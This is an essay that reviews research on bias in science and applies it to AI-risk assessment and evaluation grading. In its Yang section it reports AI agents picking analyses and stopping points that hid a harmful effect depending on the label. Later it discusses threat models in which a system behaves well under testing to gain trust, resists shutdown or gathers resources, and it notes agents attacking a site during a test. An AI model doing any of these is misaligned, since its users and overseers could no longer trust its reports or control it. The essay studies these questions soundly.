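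Koehler's explanation, according to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, is that scientists become sceptical only when a result is unexpected. This resembles the uneven scrutiny that Edwards and Smith found. Such a scientist would feel no urge to distort anything and would sincerely deny being biased. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) reported further evidence of this preference among psychologists rating short research summaries.

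Training doesn't seem to cure scientists' bias. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates, although graduate students and faculty were better at spotting weak experimental results. This suggests that people can become better at finding flaws without becoming fairer about where they look for them, but the study was a conference poster and deserves only modest weight.

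### Seventy-one teams, one dataset

By the time reviewers see a study, the researchers have already made dozens of choices. A 2018 project gave a rare view of those choices. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke recruited 158 researchers in 71 teams, gave them all the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and public housing. Before the teams saw any data, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

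The teams reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as they saw fit. They produced 1,253 estimates, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers concluded in their report, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), that prior beliefs and expertise barely predicted the results. Over 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after the organisers had coded every decision they could identify.

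Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the data and reached a different conclusion. The earlier analysis held the teams' design choices constant when testing for an effect of beliefs. If researchers' politics affect the results by affecting those choices, holding them constant hides the effect. It would be like testing whether rich parents help their children get into university by comparing only children who went to the same school. This criticism is sound even if the new results turn out to be wrong.

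Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. On average, pro-immigration teams estimated that a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population raises support for social programmes by 1.4 percentage points. Moderate teams estimated a fall of 0.8 points and anti-immigration teams a fall of 1.9. The gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams was therefore 3.3 points. After adjusting for team size, statistical skill, experience and above all academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau estimated the gap at 8.5 points, with a p-value of 0.008.

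Five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of that adjusted gap. They included whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants already in a country or as the yearly flow, and whether to use all the countries in the data. No single decision mattered much, but only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. Other participants graded each team's design without seeing its results and gave the moderate teams the highest marks. The data don't show which analyses a team tried and dropped, so nobody can tell whether the teams knowingly steered towards their conclusions.

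Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but did not reach the same conclusion. Their main objection is to the adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau categorized teams by their members' disciplines, and the adjustment compared teams only within a category. Four teams were each alone in their category, so their 80 estimates, which went against the ideology hypothesis, had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these estimates counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared when they built and weighted the estimates as Breznau had done in the 2022 paper.

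The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that the link between politics and results is close to zero without any adjustment and becomes significant only after adjusting for discipline. That can happen for good reasons, but it is unusual and often means that something is wrong with the model. Of the 84 models the critics ran, only the original authors' preferred one and two close variants showed a significant link.

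Borjas and Breznau stand by their original conclusions in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). They reply that the critics have no new evidence that would require a correction, that the original paper acknowledged its small sample, and that the claim of a coding error is false. They may be right about the word "error", since the lone teams could result from a deliberate choice of categories. But the finding is fragile either way, because it depends on leaving out four teams, which are 6% of the sample.

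In a version of the reply dated 23 June 2026, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also suggest that their critics may be biased themselves, noting that Auspurg and Brüderl have re-examined more than ten studies and found fault with every one. If half of all studies were fragile and the critics had picked ten at random, the chance of ten failures would be about one in a thousand. But people who check others' work usually pick studies that already look doubtful, so their record is weak evidence about their standards. It also has no bearing on whether the four teams should count.

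Both sides also tested how far the result depended on the choice of model. Borjas and Breznau, using a lenient threshold, found a significant effect in 88% of 883 models, while their critics found no significant effect in 81 of 84. The 883 models combined choices from Borjas and Breznau's tables, so they tended to share the features under dispute. Each side used its own judgment about which models were reasonable enough to include, and the original paper was about this kind of freedom.

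The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The unadjusted gap is small, there are only nine anti-immigration teams, and the authors call their own evidence exploratory. Political influence on the results is therefore unproven, but it can't be ruled out, because a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Neither side disputes that competent people with the same data gave very different answers. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed an earlier project of this kind and blamed the spread in its results mainly on a vague question. Once they defined precisely what the teams should estimate, the results fell within a narrow range.

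### The same numbers under another label

AI agents can write and run their own analyses, and they leave a log of every step. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) used these logs to observe steps that researchers couldn't see in the immigration project. He gave four agents the same data under different labels, in 1,800 runs on medicine, elections and military forecasting.

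The main medical task used 20,000 invented patient records in which an exposure raised the odds of throat cancer by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. An analyst could find this effect by adjusting for what was known about the patients before the exposure. The records also listed later doctor's visits and medication, and adjusting for those hid much of the harm. Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol, as COVID-19 vaccination or just as X. When asked separately, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause of this cancer and vaccination the least likely.

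Three of the four consistently reported harm when the label was alcohol and usually failed to when it was vaccination. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, reported harm in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccination runs. There are excellent reasons to doubt that a vaccine causes throat cancer, so the gap isn't a fault in itself. But a user who wants to know what a dataset shows may not realise that the answer depends partly on the agent's prior.

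To distinguish a prior belief from a distortion, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same bad adjustment made it look harmful. An agent that thought later visits belonged in an analysis of vaccines would include them in both datasets. GLM-5.2 chose the bad adjustment in 72% of vaccination runs on the first dataset, where it hid the harm, and in none on the second. For alcohol, the figures were 40% and 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it under either label. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 chose it in 66% of vaccination runs and 6% of alcohol runs on the first dataset, but never on the second.

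The agents also stopped at different points depending on the label. After first running the correct analysis on the first dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about one more command if the label was alcohol and more than four if it was vaccination. On the second dataset, where the correct analysis agreed with its prior about vaccines, the difference almost disappeared. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right. The pattern may be closer to confirmation bias, because the agents favoured conclusions they already rated as likely and had no obvious stake in.

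Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the two labels from 88 percentage points to 54. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly what effect to estimate, it reported harm in 28% of vaccination runs, and when he also marked the later visits as coming after the exposure, it reported harm in 46%. He tested this on only one agent, but the result fits what Auspurg and Brüderl found about human teams and vague questions.

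### What a person can do alone

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce their bias. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment with two kinds of instruction. Students asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible were about as biased as those who got no instruction. Others were asked to consider the opposite at each step, by imagining that the same study had produced the other result, and their bias largely disappeared. This is probably because people who already feel fair see nothing to change when told to be fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific task.

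The experiment is limited because the students had just received the instruction from an experimenter, and the studies were short and fictional. A scientist who reads hundreds of papers a year has to remember to ask the question every time, and will probably forget most often when she likes the paper.

When scientists say in advance what would change their minds, the record makes it harder to forget. McDiarmid (2021) followed 1,096 psychologists who estimated the size of several psychological effects before large groups of laboratories repeated the original experiments. The version that McDiarmid and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* reports that the psychologists changed their estimates about as much as they had predicted, though less than they should have under a Bayesian model if they trusted the results. They didn't become more critical of replications that threatened their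 beliefs. These results are much more encouraging than Mahoney's. That may be because the psychologists had committed themselves to numbers or because the replications were large and hard to dismiss, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Preregistration and blind analysis

Preregistration means filing a dated plan of the hypothesis, the data and the analysis before seeing the results. It stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one they like, but they can still choose a favourable design at the outset. An immigration researcher who knows the field, for example, could probably guess which measure would help her get the result she wants.

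In a registered report, a stricter form of preregistration, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before anyone knows the results. Mahoney suggested something similar in 1977. In his experiment, reviewers who saw no results rated the paper nearly twice as favourably as those who disliked its results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, but only 44% of registered reports did. That difference is too large to ignore, though some of it may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

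Physicists often use blind analysis, in which analysts work on real data but can't see the answer until they have finished. At Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, a team measured how fast particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock slightly off its normal rate and kept the rate secret. The analysts could look for faults and argue about corrections, but they couldn't tell whether a correction brought the answer closer to the theoretical prediction. They learned the true rate in 2021, after they had agreed that the analysis was complete.

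Blind analysis suits exploratory work better than preregistration because analysts can still respond to surprises in the data. It also directly addresses the habit Yang recorded, because analysts can't keep searching until the answer looks right if they don't know what it is. It only works if someone can hide the answer while leaving the rest of the data usable, which is easy with a clock but often hard with a document.

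### Grading a dangerous capability

Suppose an evaluator named Ines has to decide whether a new AI model can break into a company's computer network without help. She plans to have it make 200 attempts in a simulated network. Before the first attempt, she writes down that success means copying a particular file, and that the model crosses the threshold if it succeeds 40 or more times.

The model clearly succeeds in 34 of its 200 attempts and clearly fails in 146. In the other 20, it copies the file, but only after the simulation accidentally reveals a password. Ines could defend counting most of these 20 as successes or only a few. If she thinks AI is dangerous, she might count 15, since a real network could leak a password too, and the total of 49 would put the model over the threshold. If she thinks the fears are overblown, she might count three, and the model would pass as safe with a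 total of 37.

She also wants to compare the new model with an older one, which had 10 clear successes and 20 unclear cases in 200 attempts. If she knows which model produced each transcript (the record of what it did), she can judge one model more generously than the other without noticing. So a colleague removes the names, shuffles all 400 transcripts and keeps a list of which model produced each one.

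| How Ines grades the unclear cases | New model | Older model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the model, expects danger | 49 | 13 | 36 |
| Knows the model, expects safety | 37 | 25 | 12 |
| Blind and generous | 49 | 25 | 24 |
| Blind and strict | 37 | 13 | 24 |

Blind grading makes the comparison between the two models fair, because the grader treats unclear cases from both alike. But the new model still crosses the threshold only if she grades generously. To keep the result from depending on her leniency, she needs to write a rule about leaked passwords before she sees any transcripts. She probably won't foresee every problem, but she can write rules for new ones while the models' names are hidden, and record that she added them late.

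Her plan also has to cover close results. With 200 attempts and a true success rate of 20%, chance can move the count by about 11 either way, so 37 and 49 are both compatible with a model exactly at the threshold. She might decide in advance to treat any count above 30 as crossing the threshold, or to run more attempts. The better choice depends on how much worse it would be to miss a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one.

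Blinding can fail because models have recognisable styles. Ines can check by guessing which model wrote each transcript. About 200 correct guesses out of 400 is what chance would produce, but 230 would suggest that she can tell the models apart better than chance, and a colleague who doesn't know the models should then do the grading. An AI grader would need the same precautions, given how Yang's agents responded to labels.

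### From other sciences to AI risk

None of these experiments recruited people who assess AI risk, but the activities are much the same. AI researchers review papers, choose among analyses and grade unclear results, and nothing about AI suggests that they would do so more fairly than psychologists. They may have more room for bias than the immigration teams did, because they often choose the tests as well as the analysis, and they decide how hard to try to get a model to do something before concluding that it can't.

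The effect sizes in these experiments can't be applied directly to AI researchers. Mahoney's come from a few dozen reviewers in a bitter dispute, and McDiarmid's psychologists behaved far better. The experiments also don't suggest that one side in the AI debate is more biased than the other, since supporters and opponents of the death penalty both favoured studies that agreed with them. A direct test of bias among AI researchers would be inexpensive. Someone could send them two versions of a safety evaluation, with opposite results but the same planted mistake, and record who finds the mistake.

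The remedies also work better for some questions about AI than for others. Preregistration and blind grading suit tests of what a model can do now, but not the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, because there is no dataset to hide and no analysis to fix in advance. People who estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still consider how the opposite of their view could be true, and say beforehand what would change their estimate.

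The second of these is harder than it sounds. By Bayes' rule, a researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% would need an observation about five times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't to move to 5%. A researcher at 70% would need one about 2.3 times more likely if catastrophe isn't coming to move down to 50%. Many people with strong opinions about AI would struggle to name such an observation, and two people who could might name entirely different ones.

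## The starting assumptions that divide AI researchers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, puts it below 1%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both figures to illustrate how far apart experts are. Neither figure came from an experiment. Each man starts from assumptions about what advanced AI will be like, and these largely determine which observations he would find alarming.

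### Tool or agent

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for treating AI as a tool. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to bring power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People decide how much power to give a system. A company can limit what the system has access to, monitor it, have outsiders audit it and install a cut-off that stops it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly want to do this, because a badly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

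The opposing view starts from the idea that a system with almost any long-term goal will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money, computers and influence. Such a system might therefore resist shutdown and gather resources even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. In a famous thought experiment, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to make them, without any ill will towards people.

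Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system that took its orders too literally would fail early, while it could do little damage. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations, they argue, let a system make important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well.

That is a good answer for a simple system but a weaker one for a clever system. If a system can tell that people are testing it, it has a reason to behave well until they trust it. Its developers will fix the versions that misbehave, and may end up deploying one that behaved well only to gain their trust. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, which developers can address by inspecting a system's internal workings, using other AI systems to detect deception, and building further defences around it. The main disagreement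 is over whether a dangerous system would show signs of danger while it was still weak.

One premise of the tool view looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less during development. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The incident suggests that people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view should pay more attention to what happens inside AI companies. It doesn't refute them, because the damage was far from catastrophic and tighter security around tests is the kind of remedy they favour.

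Someone can also believe that AI will always be a tool and still be very worried. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI would provide, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue machine implausible. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misuse, but they would put the main defences outside the AI itself, for instance by screening orders for the materials needed to make a biological weapon.

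### Slow change or displacement

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 cases in which software predictions, such as who is likely to commit a crime, informed decisions about people. Most of the software still used decades-old statistical methods. Caution is one reason. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

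The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a direct reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It argues that hospitals and courts are among the most careful organisations, and that the boldest users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but stress that this amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures could all be right, but people who expect fast change count users while those who expect slow change count hours, much as the immigration teams chose between the number of immigrants and the yearly flow.

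Neither number is very relevant to the AI Futures Project's main claim that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years and become far more capable as a result. The companies that build AI are skilled at using it and face little regulation, so the delays seen in hospitals would hardly apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor think it more likely that AI research will be automated gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that gradual change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. Evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research could narrow this disagreement.

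People who expect such a loop often compare humans with other species. Humans wanted the land and were better at planning and toolmaking, so they drove many large animals to extinction without hating them. People who make this comparison argue that if AI systems became as superior to humans as humans are to gorillas, human laws and institutions would protect people about as well as gorillas can protect themselves.

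Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison. They argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale and that AI should be compared with people who use AI. The AI Futures Project replies that size is also hard to define, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. This answers the objection that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't address the possibility that people with good tools could keep up.

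To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor make testable predictions. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. If AI clearly outperformed them at either task, that would undermine the claim that people with tools can keep up. The AI Futures Project's view is also testable, since it would be hard to defend in 2036 if no such loop had begun.

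### Base rates or theory

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. People who trust base rates point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and they distrust long arguments in which each step merely sounds plausible. People who trust theory reply that the first event of its kind has no base rate. For example, physicists calculated the power of an atomic bomb before they had built one, though nobody could have worked it out from the record of chemical explosives.

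The theoretical argument for an AI catastrophe has roughly five steps. Companies build systems that outperform people at most things, the systems pursue long-term goals, training gives them goals that nobody intended, they seek power to achieve those goals, and people fail to stop them. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance arrives at an overall probability of 59%, while someone who gives each step 50% arrives at 3%. None of the later steps has been fully tested, so a reader's general attitude to such arguments can easily account for the difference.

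Base rates are no more precise. Freitas-Groff (2023) used different sets of past cases, and different ways of combining them, to estimate a prior probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Freitas-Groff concludes that past cases give a non-speculative reason for concern, but that most of them don't support a probability of doom above 50%. A figure like Yampolskiy's therefore needs a very strong theoretical argument, and history alone can't justify a figure near zero either.

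In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge impact that nobody has ever seen because they have records of thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts depends on size. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. That leaves personal judgment, and they don't think governments should restrict anyone's freedom on that basis.

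They do rely on past cases when they predict how fast AI will spread. Unless specific evidence suggests otherwise, they assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies to spread in the usual way. This is easier to defend than a base rate for extinction, because economists have measured how fast many technologies spread. But it still depends on choosing earlier technologies as the comparison, and someone who thinks AI is more like a new species than like electricity has no reason to accept that choice.

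The assumptions also support one another. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a closely linked set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence. A person who sees AI as a tool will look to the history of tools, which suggests that change will be slow enough to leave time to correct mistakes. A person who sees AI as an agent will look to the history of species, which is much less reassuring. Someone who cites AI being a tool, change being slow and mistakes being correctable as separate reasons for confidence is probably counting one reason several times.

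Each side also suspects the other's motives. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that giving a high estimate of the chance of doom had become a way to signal commitment within the AI safety community. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Both suspicions may be partly right, but as Little showed, an observer can rarely tell whether someone's view comes from a motive or from a different prior.

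### What 111 experts believed

Field looked for such bundles among working researchers. The survey went by email to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded, about 10%. They rated nine statements based on objections that experts had raised in earlier interviews. These six divide the two views most clearly:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
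| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

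Field found two clusters of belief. People who thought future AIs would be tools tended to think that the risks were overstated and that someone could always turn the systems off. People who expected AIs to develop drives of their own tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

These clusters are looser than two opposing camps. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Field's diagram of the clusters includes correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in the other.

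Respondents also rated how well they knew certain terms. For instrumental convergence, 63% had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The respondents least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with such terms. For example, 29% of those who knew instrumental convergence expected AIs to remain tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. Knowing the term correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated.

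Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. That could be right, but causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of astrology are presumably more likely to believe in it, but that correlation doesn't show that sceptics should study astrology.

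The survey's safety researchers also account for part of the pattern. Field's average ratings for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most were recruited through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The averages imply that none of the seven agreed that people can always turn AIs off. Only 15% of all respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than oneself) agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. But that 15% is about four people. If the seven safety researchers all knew the term, the figure without them would be a little over 20%, which is still below 41%.

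In the same data, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. A sceptic could conclude that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. That reasoning would be as good as Field's, so it seems better to accept neither conclusion.

People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half the respondents expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, so at least one in seven expected this while barely knowing the term "instrumental convergence". Specialists also often don't know the terms used in neighboring specialties. For example, 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool in machine learning.

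Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading warnings raises concern. Each participant read one of four passages chosen at random. Three warned of dangers from powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, the warnings should have had more effect. But participants read for only a few minutes, and only 87 reached the final questions, about 22 per passage, so only a large effect would have been visible.

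The evidence is slightly against ignorance as the main explanation, because in the far larger AI Impacts survey of 2023, researchers who had thought little about the subject were no less worried than the rest. A better test would randomly assign researchers to a serious course on AI safety, taught by people from both sides, and ask for their estimates again a year later.

### Where the arguments diverge

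Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what experts say when they have hours to explain themselves. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, producing more than 9,000 pairs, and searched for the points where they conflicted. A conflict counted as a root if it didn't depend on another conflict.

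| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The small remainder concerns definitions. Claims about causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root conflicts, a much larger share than they have of the premises. Values account for only about a ninth, which gives little support to the idea that optimists simply care less about human survival.

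Koçak and colleagues also compare LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually. He argues that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require software that has no faults and never develops any, even though the system keeps changing itself and people would get no second chance. Koçak and colleagues find that both men regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures applies when one failure could be final.

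Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute among all the guests as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to think of AI as something its makers design and can therefore control, while pessimists tend to think of it as a process whose results its makers can't foresee. Using a questionnaire, Field found a similar division between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent.

Podcast guests aren't a random sample of researchers, though, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them. The finding about values also depends partly on the language models' guesses, because guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unspoken. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check how conflicts were classified. Koçak and colleagues point out that the analysis could detect conflicts over values when they existed.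 Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate about AI companions, though that sample was too small to be sure.

If the dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence could in principle settle it, but most of the forecasts concern events decades away.

### The persuasion tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants worked through four stages. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

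The two groups remained far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves: a quarter gave 12% or higher, and a quarter gave 0.25% or lower. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the organisers reported few people changing their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others.

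Good reasoners with different priors can keep disagreeing, so the lack of movement doesn't prove that the participants were stubborn. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines, with no quantitative models. The two sides rarely agree on a likelihood ratio for such arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought sceptical and concerned participants together in a 2023 adversarial collaboration to look for questions whose answers would change their views.

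### What the scores can settle

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

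| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the experts had the more accurate view of AI progress by about 65. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI systems, so the right factor is probably closer to 3, about what a single outcome would give.

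Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but there the superforecasters were more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. These were mostly different experts from those who forecast AI progress, but the results are consistent with specialists tending to expect rapid change in their own field, and with AI happening to be a field that did change rapidly.

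Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, or another that current trends would continue. This supports the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The four AI results are evidence against that assumption, and they matter here because the extinction question is about AI.

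The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, so neither side can cite the tournament as proof that the better forecasters agree with them. This doesn't mean both sides are equally likely to be right, because skill at predicting next year's test scores may have little to do with skill at judging the risk of extinction.

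Even a much longer record would barely help. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. She would overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that reliably showing the other forecaster was better would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring rule. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as in a tournament, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, but 38 would still be far too few.

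The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress doesn't imply that their extinction estimate was much too low, either. Suppose one of them reached 0.38% by assuming a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that it would then kill everyone. After the surprises of 2025, she raises the first number to 90%. Her extinction estimate rises to 0.68%, still less than a quarter of the experts' 3%. To reach 3%, she would have to change her mind about what powerful AI would do, and test scores in mathematics are weak evidence about that.

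More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' picture of AI progress by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' picture by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to one. It would take around 25 independent results of the second kind to offset one of the first.

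## Funding, careers and selection as sources of bias

Forecasting records can't yet show who is right about AI catastrophe, so people often look at who funds the scientists. Critics of AI companies say that company scientists play down the danger because they profit from the product, while critics of AI safety organisations say that safety researchers exaggerate it because donors pay them to be concerned. But colleagues can also reward scientists for reaching a particular conclusion, and sometimes a field leans one way simply because of who chose to join it.

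### How a field comes to lean one way

Scientists have a financial incentive to reach a conclusion when the opposite one would lose them income, a grant or a job. An engineer whose company wants to release a model soon has a reason to find it safe. Analysts at a charity that raises money to prevent AI catastrophe have a reason to find the danger large, because the charity would have to close if there were none.

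Peers reward conclusions with respect, invitations and friendship, so scientists can feel pressure to conform even when no money is at stake. At a company that releases a new model every few weeks, colleagues may tire of someone who keeps raising doubts. In a group where most people expect a catastrophe, someone who puts the chance at 0.1% may seem not to have understood the arguments.

Selection can tilt a field even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 young researchers are very worried about AI, and 20 of them go into safety research, along with nine of the other 900. About 69% of the new safety researchers will then be very worried, compared with 10% of the group they came from. The reverse happens at a company that builds advanced models if worried people don't apply or soon resign. Field's survey is a small example, because most of its few safety researchers came through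 the fellowship programme that funded it. Their answers may be sincere, but they provide less independent evidence than answers from the same number of people recruited separately.

Funders can also introduce bias by choosing which scientists to support. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest scientists whose views or methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. In cardiology, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in the field. A foundation that worries about AI could do the same by funding only researchers who share its worry. Because this selection doesn't require anyone to distort results, an investigation into misconduct would not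 detect it.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

The best measurements of the effect of funding on research come from medicine, where researchers can compare thousands of similar trials with different sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The ratios below show how much more or less common each outcome was when the manufacturer sponsored the trial.

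| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
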